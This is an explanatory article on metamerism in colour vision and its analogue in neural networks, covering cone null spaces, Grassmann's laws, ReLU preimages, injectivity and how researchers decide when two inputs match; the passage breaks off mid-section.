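# Metamers of neural networks: colour matching as a model for inputs that a network treats as the same

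## What is metamerism in colour vision?

In colour science, metamerism occurs when two lights with different spectra look exactly alike. Such lights are called metamers. *Formulae for generating standard and individual human cone spectral sensitivities* (Stockman and Rider, 2023) gives the usual example of a yellow light that matches a mixture of red and green lights. Colour screens rely on metamerism. A monitor mixes light from only three kinds of source, so its picture of a lemon almost never emits the spectrum that a real lemon reflects, but it still looks right. Researchers have since applied the idea to artificial neural networks, using terms and mathematics from colour science.

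### From a spectrum to three numbers

A light's spectrum describes how much power it carries at each wavelength. Humans see wavelengths from roughly 400 to 700 nanometres. In daylight, colour vision depends on three classes of receptor at the back of the eye, the long-, middle- and short-wavelength-sensitive (L, M and S) cones. Each class has a sensitivity curve, which shows how readily its cones absorb photons of each wavelength. Stockman and Rider, whose formulae reproduce the International Commission on Illumination's standard curves, put the absorption peaks of the L, M and S pigments at 551.9, 529.8 and 416.9 nanometres. The curves are broad and overlap, especially the L and M curves.

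A single cone cannot distinguish colours. A photon's wavelength affects the chance that the cone absorbs it, but every absorbed photon has the same effect, so the cone's output depends only on how many it absorbs. The physiologist William Rushton stated this as the principle of univariance in a 1970 lecture, excerpted by Today in Science History, saying that output depends on the number of photons caught "but not upon what quanta are caught". *The Method of Silent Substitution for Examining Melanopsin Contributions to Pupil Control* illustrates the principle with three single-wavelength lights. One is at the receptor's peak sensitivity, and the other two are on either side, where sensitivity is half as high, and have twice the power of the first. All three excite the receptor equally. An eye with only this receptor could not tell a change of wavelength from a change of intensity. People see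 colour because the visual system compares the outputs of three types of cone.

To get the response of the L cones, multiply the light's power at each wavelength by the L sensitivity there, and add up the products:

L = ∫ x(λ) l(λ) dλ

Here x(λ) is the spectrum and l(λ) the sensitivity curve; the M and S cones have the same formula with their own curves. Instruments measure spectra at intervals, so in practice x is a list of numbers and the integral is a sum. Stack the three sensitivity curves as the rows of a matrix **S** (the whole table, not the S cones) and the formula becomes

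r = **S**x

where r holds the three cone responses. With one sample every 10 nanometres from 400 to 700, x has 31 entries and r has three. Most of the information in the spectrum is gone at this point, and no later stage can get it back. If two lights produce the same r, the brain has nothing with which to separate them, however elaborate its processing. (In dim light a fourth receptor, the rod, joins in and the account changes.)

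### A worked case with four wavelength bands

The arithmetic is easier to follow on an invented eye that divides the spectrum into four bands.

| | Band 1 | Band 2 | Band 3 | Band 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First cone's sensitivity | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second cone's sensitivity | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Third cone's sensitivity | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Light x | 5 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Light y | 2 | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| Difference, y − x | −3 | 6 | −4 | 2 |

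For light x, the first cone responds with 2·5 + 1·2 = 12, the second with 2 + 12 + 3 = 17, and the third with 6 + 6 = 12. For light y, the responses in the same order are 4 + 8 = 12, 8 + 4 + 5 = 17, and 2 + 10 = 12. Each cone responds equally to both lights, so this eye cannot tell them apart, even though they differ in every band.

The lights match because their difference, (−3, 6, −4, 2) in the last row of the table, produces zero response in every cone. For the first cone, the gain in band 2 makes up for the loss in band 1, and the gains and losses cancel for the other cones too. In general, **S**x = **S**y exactly when **S**(y − x) = 0, which means that the difference between the lights lies in the *null space* of **S**, the set of all changes that the matrix sends to zero. The colour scientist Günter Wyszecki called such differences *metameric blacks*, because they produce the same response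 as no light at all. A nonzero metameric black is not itself a light, because it has negative power in some places. Cone sensitivities are never negative, so a change that adds power in one place must remove it somewhere else to leave every response the same. Jim Worthey gives an example from real lamps. He mixes three LEDs to match standard daylight, then subtracts the daylight from the mixture. The resulting metameric black is a curve that crosses zero repeatedly.

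Adding any multiple t of the null direction to x leaves the responses at 12, 17 and 12, but the sum is a possible light only if no band has negative power. Band 2 reaches zero at t = −1/3 and band 3 reaches zero at t = 3/2, so the metamers of x form a segment from (6, 0, 7⅓, 2⅓) to (½, 11, 0, 6). For some lights the segment is a single point. For example, (1, 0, 0, 0), which has all its power in band 1, has no metamer but itself, because a step either way along the null direction makes band 2 or band 3 negative.

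Real spectra can vary in far more ways without changing the cone responses, because with 31 samples and three cones the null space has 28 dimensions. *Colorimetry*, a handbook chapter on colour measurement by Brainard and Stockman, describes how to generate many metamers of a light by computing a set of basis vectors for the null space and adding a different random weighted sum of them to the light each time. Anyone who wants lights that a lamp could emit must also discard any result with negative power at some wavelength.

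### Matching divides lights into classes

Nineteenth-century experimenters had no access to cone responses. They had observers who said whether two patches of light looked the same, and they found that these judgements obey a few simple rules, which now carry the name of Hermann Grassmann. Brainard and Stockman list four:

- Symmetry: if X matches Y, then Y matches X.
- Transitivity: if X matches Y and Y matches Z, then X matches Z.
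- Proportionality: if X matches Y, then X and Y still match after both are made n times as strong.
- Additivity: if W matches X and Y matches Z, then W and Y together match X and Z together.

The first two, with the fact that a light matches itself, make matching an equivalence relation. It sorts all lights into *equivalence classes*. Each light belongs to exactly one class and matches every light in that class and no others. Koenderink, van Doorn and Gegenfurtner (2021), in *RGB Colors and Ecological Optics*, identify a colour with such a class, a set of spectra that differ only by what they call black beams.

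Additivity is the most useful of the laws because it lets an experimenter who has measured matches for single wavelengths calculate the matches for any spectrum made up of them, without a new experiment for each spectrum. In a special case of additivity, adding the same light to both sides of a match keeps the match. In the four-band eye, adding (1, 1, 1, 1) to x and to y raises the responses to 15, 21 and 15 on both sides. Brainard and Stockman report that the laws have held up well under extensive testing, and they describe colour matching as linear "to a first approximation".

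Another regularity is the persistence of matches. Two lights that match in one setting still match, to a good approximation, when the surroundings change, even though the surroundings can alter how both lights look. So the theory predicts whether two lights look the same, but not, by itself, what they look like.

### Cohen's projection

Light x and light y have something in common, and it is natural to want to isolate it. The psychologist Jozef Cohen found a formula that does so. Put the three sensitivity curves into the columns of a matrix A (so A is **S** turned on its side) and compute

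R = A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ

Aᵀ first converts a light x into the three cone responses. The middle factor turns these into three weights, and A mixes the sensitivity curves according to those weights. The result, Rx, is the mixture of sensitivity curves closest to x by least squares. Cohen called it the *fundamental metamer*. The remainder, x − Rx, is a metameric black.

For light x in the example, the fundamental metamer Rx is about (4.03, 3.94, 4.71, 3.65) and the remainder is (0.97, −1.94, 1.29, −0.65). For light y the remainder is (−2.03, 4.06, −2.71, 1.35), but the fundamental metamer is the same, as it is for all members of a class. *Relationship To Cohen’s Work* (2009) points out that R is also the same for any valid set of colour-matching curves used in A, including cone sensitivities.

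Koenderink and colleagues would object to calling Rx "the part of the light that the eye sees", because least squares needs a notion of distance between spectra, and in their view the space of light beams has no natural one. They call methods of this kind common in the literature but ill considered. In the four-band example, suppose someone records band 2 in units half as large, so that its power figures double and its sensitivities halve. Nothing physical has changed, and x and y are still metamers. But Cohen's formula now picks out a different light, (5.26, 1.48, 6.35, 2.83) in the old units, as the fundamental metamer of both. The eye determines the class of metamers, but the choice of one member to represent it depends partly on the units. That member may not even be a physically possible light. In the original units, the fundamental metamer of (1, 0, 0, 0) has negative power in band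 3.

### The matching experiment

In the standard experiment, an observer looks at a small disc split into two halves. One half shows a test light of a single wavelength. The other shows a mixture of three fixed lights, the *primaries*, and the observer adjusts their strengths until the two halves look the same. Brainard and Stockman illustrate the method with measurements by Stiles and Burch, who used primaries at 645, 526 and 444 nanometres. The three settings, plotted against test wavelength, are the *colour-matching functions*.

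Usually no mixture of the three primaries matches the test light, because real primaries cannot excite one class of cone alone. The observer then has to move one primary to the test side, and the experimenter records its strength as a negative number.

In the four-band eye, a colour match can identify the metameric black even if nobody knows the cone sensitivities. Suppose the test light is in band 3 and the primaries are in bands 1, 2 and 4. The observer will find that 4 units of the test light plus 3 units of the first primary match 6 units of the second plus 2 units of the third. Subtracting the first mixture from the second gives (−3, 6, −4, 2), which is the null direction and therefore the metameric black.

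Matching experiments determine the cones' sensitivity curves only up to an invertible linear transformation, as Brainard and Stockman explain. In the example, replacing the first cone's curve with the sum of the first two, (2, 2, 2, 1), leaves every match unchanged, because the null space is the same. Much of the other evidence that researchers needed to choose among the candidate curves came from dichromats, who lack one class of cone. If their two remaining classes are normal, dichromats accept every match that a person with three classes makes, plus many more, and the extra matches help to determine the individual curves. Genetic tests can now confirm which pigments an observer has. The cone curves in today's standard are based partly on people's reports that two half-discs looked the same.

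### When a match breaks

Whether two lights match depends on the observer's cone sensitivities. If the invented eye's third cone had sensitivities (0, 0, 2, 2) instead of (0, 0, 1, 2), the first two responses would stay equal, but the third would be 18 for light x and 14 for light y. Lights that match for one observer can therefore look different to another, which is called *observer metamerism*.

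People's eyes differ enough to affect which lights match. Before light reaches the cones, it passes through the lens and, at the centre of gaze, the yellow macular pigment. According to Stockman and Rider, the standard observer's lens lets through only 1.7 per cent of the light at 400 nanometres. Brainard and Stockman report that lens density varies by as much as 25 per cent either side of the mean among young adults and rises with age, and that the peak density of the macular pigment ranges from zero to about 1.2. Density is a logarithmic measure, so a macular pigment with a peak density of about 1.2 absorbs over nine-tenths of the light at 460 nanometres. The cone pigments also have common genetic variants. One of these, a single amino acid change in the L pigment, shifts that cone's sensitivity by several nanometres.

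Two observers with different sensitivity curves still agree on every match if one set of curves is an invertible linear recombination of the other. If no linear transformation turns the first observer's curves into the second's, then some pair of lights matches for the first and not for the second. Brainard and Stockman credit this result to Horn and also apply it to cameras. A camera whose sensor curves are not linear recombinations of human cone curves will record some pairs of lights as identical that people can distinguish, or the reverse.

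A match between surfaces can also fail when the illumination changes. A surface reflects a certain fraction of the light in each band, so the light reaching the eye is that fraction times the power of the illumination. Suppose the two lists in the table are reflectances in tenths, so that the first surface reflects 0.5, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.3 of the light in the four bands. Under a lamp that gives 10 units in every band, the reflected lights are x and y, and the surfaces match. If the lamp's output in band 4 doubles, the first surface reflects (5, 2, 6, 6), which produces responses of 12, 20 and 18. The second reflects (2, 8, 2, 10), which produces responses of 12, 22 and 22. The surfaces no longer match, although only the lamp has changed. This is called *illuminant metamerism*, and it is why trousers and a jacket that match under shop lighting may not match elsewhere.

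The new lamp also produces new metamers. A surface with reflectances 0.2, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.4 matches the first surface under the new lamp but not under the old one. This happens because the illumination is in effect part of the sensitivity matrix, so changing the lamp changes the matrix and its null space.

### How common metamers are in natural scenes

In *Frequency of metamerism in natural scenes*, Foster, Amano and colleagues (2006) looked for metamers in 50 rural and urban scenes in the Minho region of Portugal, using a hyperspectral camera, which records a spectrum at every pixel. They drew 3,000 random pixels from each scene, giving about 4.5 million pairs per scene, and calculated each pair's colour difference under two very different daylights, one bluish (25,000 kelvin) and one reddish (4,000 kelvin). A pair counted as metameric if the difference was too small to see under the bluish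 daylight but visible under the reddish one.

Between one in a million and one in ten thousand pairs of points matched under the first daylight but differed under the second, depending on how large the second difference had to be. Such pairs are very rare mostly because two random points in a landscape seldom look alike under the first daylight; only about three pairs in ten thousand did. The paper's headline estimate is that 1 to 10 per cent of those matching pairs no longer matched under the second daylight, but its detailed results for its main settings are higher. In scenes with mostly vegetation, the typical share was about 65 per cent when any visible difference counted, and about 4 per cent when the difference had to be four times the threshold.

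The metamers that Foster and colleagues counted are near-matches that an observer cannot tell apart. No pair in the data produced exactly equal responses. The frequency of metamers depends on the scene and on where the limits of discrimination are set. In *Predicting frequency of metamerism in natural scenes by entropy of colors*, Feng and Foster (2012) tried to predict this frequency from the entropy of a scene's colours, a measure of how varied they are. Such a prediction would avoid the need to compare millions of pairs.

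Foster (2025), in *Frequency of mismatching surface colors in the wild*, used real changes in daylight instead of simulated ones. He compared images of the same 18 outdoor scenes taken 1 to 15 minutes apart, while the sun and the shadows moved. Of the pairs that matched in the first image, a median of 63 per cent differed visibly in the second, and 6 per cent differed by more than four times the threshold. When he applied the older simulated change of daylight to the same scenes, the figures were 26 per cent and less than 0.02 per cent. In four scenes that he followed for several hours, the estimated share with a visible difference rose from 34 per cent after a minute to 62 per cent after an hour.

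Much of this is not strictly metamerism, because even two patches of the same paint, with identical reflectances, will stop matching when a shadow falls across one of them. But brightness alone does not explain the result. When Foster repeated the calculation using only differences in hue and colourfulness, 60 per cent of the matching pairs still stopped matching.

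## Which parts of the colour account carry over to a network, and which fail?

Like the eye, an artificial neural network turns one list of numbers into another, and different inputs can give the same result. But the theory of colour matching also relies on each cone having a fixed sensitivity curve and responding with a weighted sum. Most networks do something more complicated, so some of the most useful results about lights fail for them.

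### A network as a chain of stages

A network takes in a list of numbers x, such as the brightness of every pixel in an image, and passes it through a series of stages. In the simplest kind, each stage is a set of units. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant called the bias. Up to this point it resembles a cone, with weights in place of a sensitivity curve, except that weights can be negative. Then it applies a nonlinear function to the sum. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero:

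ReLU(z) = max(z, 0)

A ReLU unit is *active* if its sum is positive and *silent* otherwise. The outputs of all the units in a stage are its activations, which the next stage takes as input. In a classifier, the last stage produces one score for each class, and the decision is the class with the highest score. Training adjusts the weights and biases in small steps until the outputs fit a large set of examples.

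Write Fᵢ(x) for the activations at stage i, F(x) for the scores and D(x) for the decision. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, define a *preimage* of x at each of these points:

- at stage i, all inputs x* with Fᵢ(x*) = Fᵢ(x);
- at the scores, all inputs x* with F(x*) = F(x);
- at the decision, all inputs x* with D(x*) = D(x).

The stage preimage lies inside the score preimage, which lies inside the decision preimage. (The paper prints the second inclusion sign the wrong way round.) The network computes its scores only from the activations at stage i, so equal activations lead to equal scores, and equal scores lead to the same decision. The reverse does not hold. For example, the network can classify two photographs as "dog" with quite different scores.

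If one stage merges two inputs, no later stage can separate them, just as the brain cannot separate two lights that produce the same cone responses. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) note in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* that activations at earlier stages can still differ, and usually do. The match constrains later stages only if everything they receive passes through the matched stage. Many networks have residual connections, which carry activations around a stage and add them back afterwards. Two inputs could match on one branch and differ on the other, so Feather and colleagues made metamers only at points where all the branches had come together.

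An image classifier has to merge some inputs. A typical one reduces 150,528 numbers (224 by 224 pixels in three colour channels) to 1,000 scores, and no continuous function can do that without sending different inputs to the same output. This merging can happen entirely in the last step. Jacobsen and colleagues built a classifier in which every stage is reversible, so its final list of numbers is as long as its input. The classifier then uses some of those numbers as scores and ignores the rest. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, it had an error rate of 29.5 per cent, compared with 28.7 per cent for VGG19 and 24.7 per cent for ResNet50, two ordinary networks.

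### What carries over

If a match means exactly equal activations, two of Grassmann's laws, symmetry and transitivity, hold for any network. Matching is also reflexive, so each stage sorts all possible inputs into equivalence classes, each of which is the preimage of one activation pattern. Dehghani (2026), in *Neural Logic, Invariance, and the Retina*, similarly describes each neuron in McCulloch and Pitts's 1943 model as corresponding to the class of preceding events that are sufficient to make it fire.

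The null space carries over to any linear stage that has fewer outputs than inputs. A ReLU stage is linear, apart from its biases, until the ReLU is applied. Behrmann, Dittmer and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Invariance and Robustness via Invertibility of ReLU-Networks*, give an example with 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. The first stage of their network has 100 units, whose weighted sums leave a null space of at least 684 dimensions before the ReLU discards anything. They altered an image of a 3 to look like a 6, and again to look like a 4, without changing any of the 100 activations.

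### A stage with two units

The differences from colour show up in a stage with only two inputs and two units:

h = (ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2), ReLU(x₁ − x₂))

| Active units | Example input | Activations | All inputs with the same activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | (3, 1) | (2, 2) | (3, 1) only |
| Second | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) + t(1, 1), for t ≤ ½ |
| First | (1, 3) | (2, 0) | (1, 3) + t(1, −1), for t ≤ 1 |
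| Neither | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | every point with x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2 and x₁ ≤ x₂ |

Behrmann and colleagues explain how to find the preimage for any ReLU stage. Each active unit gives an equation, because a metamer must produce the same sum at that unit. Each silent unit gives only an inequality, because a metamer's sum there can be any value that is not positive. For the input (3, 1), there are two equations and one solution. For (1, 0), the equation x₁ − x₂ = 1 describes a line, and the inequality x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2 limits it to a half-line ending at (1.5, 0.5), where the first unit is about to become active. For (1, 3), the metamers form a half-line in a different direction, and for (0, 1), they fill a wedge of the plane.

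A preimage can also be bounded without being a single point. Suppose the stage has a third unit, ReLU(−x₁ − x₂ − 2). This unit outputs zero at (1, 0) but becomes active when x₁ + x₂ falls below −2, so the half-line becomes a segment from (−0.5, −1.5) to (1.5, 0.5).

A metameric black is a difference between lights that has no effect on the eye, whichever light it is added to. The two-unit stage has no equivalent, because whether a change affects its activations depends on the starting input. For example, subtracting (0.5, 0.5) from (1, 0) leaves the activations at (0, 1), but subtracting it from (3, 1) changes them from (2, 2) to (1, 2).

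Additivity fails for the same reason. The inputs (1, 0) and (0.5, −0.5) match, since both give (0, 1). Adding (2, 0) to each changes the activations to (1, 3) and (0, 3), because the first unit becomes active for only one of the inputs. A few measured matches therefore don't predict the rest, although they do for lights, and an experimenter who knows that two inputs match can infer almost nothing about what will happen when both change in the same way.

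Proportionality also fails here, this time because of the bias of −2. Tripling both inputs gives (3, 0) and (1.5, −1.5), with activations (1, 3) and (0, 3). In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies every activation by the same number, so proportionality holds, although additivity still fails.

If two lights are metamers, any mixture of them in proportions that add up to one is a metamer of both. The same is true of inputs to a single ReLU stage, but not to a chain of them. For a single stage, the equations and inequalities in the table describe convex sets, meaning that each set contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. Now add a second stage that outputs a single score, h₁ + h₂. The input (3, 1), which had no metamers at the first stage, scores 4, as does every input on a bent line that runs vertically from (3, −1) to (3,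 3) and turns diagonally left at each end. The point (1, 5) is on this line, but the point halfway between it and (3, 1) is (2, 3), which scores 3 and so is not a metamer of either.

### The null space at a single input

Each input usually has its own null space, although no single null space works for all inputs. The *Jacobian* of a stage at an input x is a table with a row for each activation and a column for each input number. Each entry is the rate at which that activation changes as that input number changes. A very small step from x in any direction in the Jacobian's null space leaves the activations unchanged, to a first approximation.

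*ReLU Networks as Random Functions* (2025) explains that ReLU networks divide the input space into convex regions with flat sides, and that within each region the network applies one fixed linear map plus a constant. The Jacobian is therefore the same throughout a region, and moving the input along its null space does not change the output until the input reaches the region's edge. The two-unit stage has four regions, one for each row of the table. With n units there could be up to 2ⁿ regions, but *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) notes that many of these would be extremely rare or would need inputs far outside a system's normal range.

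If the input has d numbers and the Jacobian has rank r (the number of independent directions that affect the activations), the null space has d − r dimensions. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses d − r as the local dimension of the set of metamers for networks whose inputs are graphs (nodes joined by links). In the two-unit stage, the formula correctly gives 0, 1, 1 and 2 for the four rows of the table.

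The null space of a network's Jacobian does not always identify the network's metamers. For example, a network that computes x² from a single number has a slope of 2 at x = 1, so the null space there contains only zero, yet −1 is a metamer of 1. At x = 0 the slope is zero, so the dimension of the null space, d − r, is 1, but 0 has no metamers. The null space at a point describes only very small changes from that point, so an experimenter who makes a large change has to check the activations again afterwards.

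When a network is smooth and has no flat-sided regions, its preimages are generally curved. *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks II* (2021) works through a small network whose equivalence classes are curved lines. One can still follow such a curve by taking a short step along the null space of J, the Jacobian from input to output, then recomputing J and repeating. Benfenati, Ferrara and colleagues (2024) do this for Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, in *Unveiling Transformer Perception by Exploring Input Manifolds*. At each point they compute JᵀJ and pick at random one of the directions that this matrix sends to zero. J sends the same directions to zero, since vᵀJᵀJv is the squared length of Jv.

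Each step leaves the curve slightly, so long steps drift away from the true preimage, while short steps need many iterations to cover the same distance. The computation needed for each step also grows as the cube of the number of input dimensions. Benfenati and colleagues start from embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words or image patches inside the model, so their method may reach a point that doesn't correspond to any actual word.

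*A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks I. Theoretical foundations* (2022) uses a narrower definition of equivalence than colour science does. It counts two inputs as equivalent only if a path joins them along which the output never changes. For example, 1 and −1 are not equivalent under x², even though their outputs are equal. The paper shows that, for the smooth networks it considers, the inputs that produce a given output can form several separate pieces, each of which is its own equivalence class. A search that follows null directions can explore only the piece it starts in.

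### Where the sensitivities come from

People's cones differ, but all normal observers have three classes of cone with broadly similar curves. A network's weights start as random numbers, and some of that randomness remains after training. Suppose a corner pixel is black, with value zero, in every training image. Ordinary training adjusts a first-stage weight in proportion to the input it multiplies, so the weights on that pixel never change. If someone later brightens the pixel, the response depends on its random starting weights. The same is true of any pattern of pixels absent from the training images. *Credit Assignment via Neural Manifold Noise Correlation* (2026) states that in later stages, too, the response to directions outside the range of the training data is essentially undefined, and the random starting weights determine it.

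Two networks of the same design can have different metamers. In *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022) trained two image classifiers on the same data, changing only the random starting weights. They then made images that one network represented in nearly the same way as a set of originals, and showed them to the other network. The two networks chose the same class for only 52 per cent of the images made using one network and 35 per cent of those made using the other.

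In a language model, the sensitivities also depend on the text. A transformer's attention stages replace each word's activations with a weighted average over several words, and they calculate the weights from the same activations. One part of the input therefore multiplies another. A simple example is a unit that computes x₁x₂. Raising x₁ by 1 raises the output by 3 at (2, 3) but has no effect at (2, 0), so x₁ has nothing like a fixed sensitivity curve, even within a small region.

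*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) uses matrices to reproduce a language model's output for a single text. Golden ran a text through models such as Llama 3 and Gemma 3 and held the attention weights, and the other factors that depend on the input, at their values for that text. The rest of the calculation is linear, and the resulting matrices reproduced the model's output with an error of about one part in a million. But the matrices were different for every text, and each set was accurate only for the text it came from. Two inputs whose difference lies in the null space of these matrices are also not necessarily metamers, because changing the input would change the factors that Golden held fixed, and that could change the output.

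### Stages with more numbers than the input

The colour example suggests that information is lost because a few numbers have to represent many. But a network stage often has more units than the input has numbers, and if such a stage were linear, it would normally keep different inputs distinct. With ReLU units, whether the stage merges inputs depends on how many units are active, which varies from input to input.

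*Optimal lower Lipschitz bounds for ReLU layers, saturation, and phase retrieval* (2025) gives the exact condition for a ReLU stage to be *injective*, meaning that it never sends two different inputs to the same output. A stage is injective if and only if, at every input, the weights of the active units span the whole input space. With n input numbers, at least n units must therefore be active at every input. *Globally Injective ReLU Networks* (Puthawala, Kothari and colleagues, 2020) proves that a stage with fewer than 2n units cannot be injective. Roughly, a unit that is active at x is inactive at −x, so the stage needs n units for each. Exactly 2n units can be enough. If a stage outputs both ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) for every input number, subtracting the second from the first gives back x.

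A stage with random weights needs more units to be injective. In *The injectivity threshold of a Gaussian ReLU layer*, Xie (2026) considers stages with independent, normally distributed weights and no biases. About half of the units are active at any particular input, so a little over 2n units suffice for most inputs. But injectivity depends on the worst input, the one with the fewest active units. Xie proves that as the stage grows, the probability of injectivity tends to zero below a certain ratio of units to input numbers and to one above it. This threshold lies between 4 and 7, and numerical calculations put it near 6.698.

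Behrmann and colleagues also trained a network with a stage of this sort. It learned the same digits as the small network described above, but its first stage had 3,500 units, about 4.5 for each pixel. For test images that activated at least 784 of these units, as many as there are pixels, the preimage was a single point. Images that activated fewer than about 720 had unbounded preimages, and those in between had some bounded and some unbounded ones. So the same stage can have metamers for one image and none for another. Some lights also have no metamers for the four-band eye, but there the cause is that power cannot be negative.

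Limits on the input matter for networks as well. Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum. If the inputs to the two-unit stage can't be negative, the half-line through (1, 0) shrinks to the segment from (1, 0) to (1.5, 0.5). Puthawala and colleagues point out that a stage that merges some inputs can still keep all the inputs in a smaller set distinct. For example, a stage that applies ReLU to each input number merges many inputs but loses nothing when all the numbers are positive.

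Not every nonlinear function merges inputs. A *leaky* ReLU multiplies negative sums by a small number, such as 0.01, instead of replacing them with zero. This change makes the two-unit stage injective, so the inputs (1, 0) and (0.5, −0.5) no longer match, but their activations, (−0.01, 1) and (−0.02, 1), differ by only 0.01. Behrmann and colleagues point out that, in general, such functions only replace exact matches with very close ones. Whether these count as matches depends on the tolerance the experimenter chooses.

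### The shape of preimages in trained networks

In *Approximate Feature Collisions in Neural Nets*, Li, Zhang and Malik (2019) looked for large sets of matching inputs in working classifiers. The two-unit example illustrates their theory. If fewer units are active than there are input dimensions, the inputs that match a target form a convex polytope, a flat-sided figure that may extend without limit. Its dimension is at least the number of input dimensions minus the number of active units. To find a corner of the polytope, they chose one silent unit and searched for an input that made its sum as negative as possible while the active units kept their values. They repeated this with other silent units to find more corners. Any mixture of the corners should then match too.

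One test used a digit classifier with two hidden stages of 256 units. The search started from a digit that was clearly not a 7 and found five images, the corners of a polytope, that matched a particular image of a 7 at the first stage. The corners did not look like 7s, but the network classified all 2,000 random mixtures of them as 7s, with a confidence of 1.0. The corners were about an eighth as far apart as two typical digits. VGG-16, a much larger network for photographs, also put all 2,000 mixtures from each polytope in the target's class.

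Li and colleagues attribute these polytopes to ReLU and conclude that more training data could not get rid of them. For the digit network, ReLU is only part of the explanation. With 784 pixels and 256 units, the first stage would have a null space of at least 528 dimensions even if every unit were active. In a wider stage, the number of active units depends on the weights, so training could affect whether an image has metamers. The matches that Li and colleagues found were also approximate. They restricted one search to images assembled from pieces of real photographs, so that the polytope's corners would look different. The network still put the mixtures in the target's class, but the average confidence fell from 0.999 for one target to 0.800 for the mixtures.

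Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, studied a larger kind of set, the images to which a classifier assigns nearly the same confidence for one class. They start from a source photograph, such as a goose, and try to turn it into a target image, such as a Scottish terrier, without lowering the confidence in "goose". At each step they take the difference between the current image and the target, remove the part that lies along the gradient (the direction in which the confidence changes fastest), and move some way along what is left. Because the set is curved, even this step can lower the confidence a little, so they add a small correction to raise it again.

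The method worked for almost any pair of photographs. With a standard ResNet-50 and about 1,000 sources, each paired with five targets, the final images were practically indistinguishable from the targets. The average confidence in the source class was 0.99 for the source images and 0.96 along the straight lines from each source to its final images. These lines cross many of the network's regions, and Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest why a direction that has no effect in one region can also have none in the others. For a single output in a space of d dimensions, the directions with no effect in one region make up d − 1 dimensions, and those with no effect in any of n regions typically still make up d − n. An image has 150,000 numbers, so many such directions can remain even when a line crosses many regions.

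Balasubramanian and colleagues describe the set as star-like, with the source at the centre and a straight spoke towards each target. The spokes do not fill out a solid region, since the average confidence was only 0.56 in the triangle between a source and two of its final images. A class of metameric lights cannot have this shape, because the class contains every mixture of its members.

These images match in only one number, like lights seen by an eye with a single type of receptor, so they are easier to produce than images that match at an inner stage. Even when a ResNet-50 assigns "goose" the same confidence for an image of a goose and one that looks like a terrier, its activations for the two may be very different at every stage before the scores.

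## Who decides that two inputs match when there is no observer?

In a colour-matching experiment, two half-discs match when a person says they look the same. A network gives no such report, so the experimenter has to choose which activations to compare, how to measure the difference between them, and how small a difference counts as a match. Each choice affects which inputs are metamers.

### From equal responses to equal appearance

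Even for colour, inferring what a person sees from their cone responses requires an extra assumption. The physiologist G. S. Brindley argued in 1960 that nerve signals and sensations belong to different realms of discourse, so any argument from one to the other needs an explicit *linking hypothesis*. The only general one he considered rigorous enough was that if two stimuli send physically indistinguishable signals from the sense organs to the brain, the person's reports of them must also be indistinguishable. Morgan, Melmoth and Solomon (2013) give the colour version in *Linking hypotheses underlying Class A and Class B methods*: two lights that cause equal photon catches in all three classes of cone must produce the same sensation.

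Teller (1984), in *Linking Propositions*, separated this idea from others that resemble it:

- Identity: identical states of the nervous system produce identical sensations.
- Contrapositive: if two sensations differ, the underlying states differ.
- Converse: identical sensations imply identical states.

Identity and its contrapositive are logically equivalent, and Teller thought they were probably the most widely accepted of all such propositions, because no later stage can recreate lost information. The converse does not follow from them, because two stimuli that affect the receptors differently can still look the same if the difference is lost at a later stage. Teller therefore weakened the converse to say that if two stimuli look the same, their signals must become indistinguishable somewhere in the system, and recommended using this form until someone found a counterexample. The converse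 had already been useful in colour science, where the existence of metamers led to the idea that the eye has only a few kinds of receptor.

Teller and Pugh named the limit of this "somewhere" the *bridge locus*, the set of neurons whose activity is the immediate basis of perception. Movshon (2013), in *Three comments on Teller's "bridge locus"*, doubts that there is a single such stage. At least two-thirds of the possible connections between visual areas of the cortex exist, so information can take many routes.

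For a network, the counterpart of Identity is that two inputs with equal activations at a stage everything passes through must produce equal outputs, which follows from arithmetic. Equal outputs don't guarantee equal activations at every such stage, so the unrestricted converse fails, as it does for people. Arithmetic can't determine which stage of the network, if any, corresponds to what a person sees.

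Teller reports an objection by H. B. Barlow and others that nerve responses vary even when a stimulus is repeated, so two identical states might never occur. She proposed comparing responses statistically over many trials. An ordinary trained image classifier has no such noise. The same image gives the same activations every time, apart from rounding, so even a tiny difference between two images' activations is repeatable. Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024), whose *InversionView* method finds inputs with similar activations, note that different inputs to a realistic network rarely produce identical activations. Experimenters therefore usually accept a near match.

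### The stage

In a simple chain of stages, moving the comparison to a later stage can only add exact metamers. If the experimenter accepts approximate matches, moving it later can also remove some of them. Suppose a unit's activation h is 10 for the reference input and 10.5 for another input, a difference of 5 per cent. If the next unit computes ReLU(h − 9), its activations are 1 and 1.5, a difference of 50 per cent. An experimenter who accepts differences of up to 10 per cent will find a match at the earlier stage but not at the later one.

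Huang and colleagues saw something similar in a small transformer that counts how often a letter occurs in a string. At one point in the network, the activations for a reference string with three g's were closer to those for some strings with four g's than to those for another string with three. One processing step later, only strings with three g's were within the tolerance, which was the same throughout. In the next layer, strings with three of some other letter also matched.

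A close match at one stage does not guarantee a match at the output, so Feather and colleagues also required that their classifiers give each metamer the same label as its reference. For networks trained without labels, they added a simple linear classifier to apply the same check.

### The distance

Activations at one stage may be hundreds of times larger than at another, so a fixed distance would mean different things at different stages. A common solution is to divide the Euclidean distance by the size of the reference's activations:

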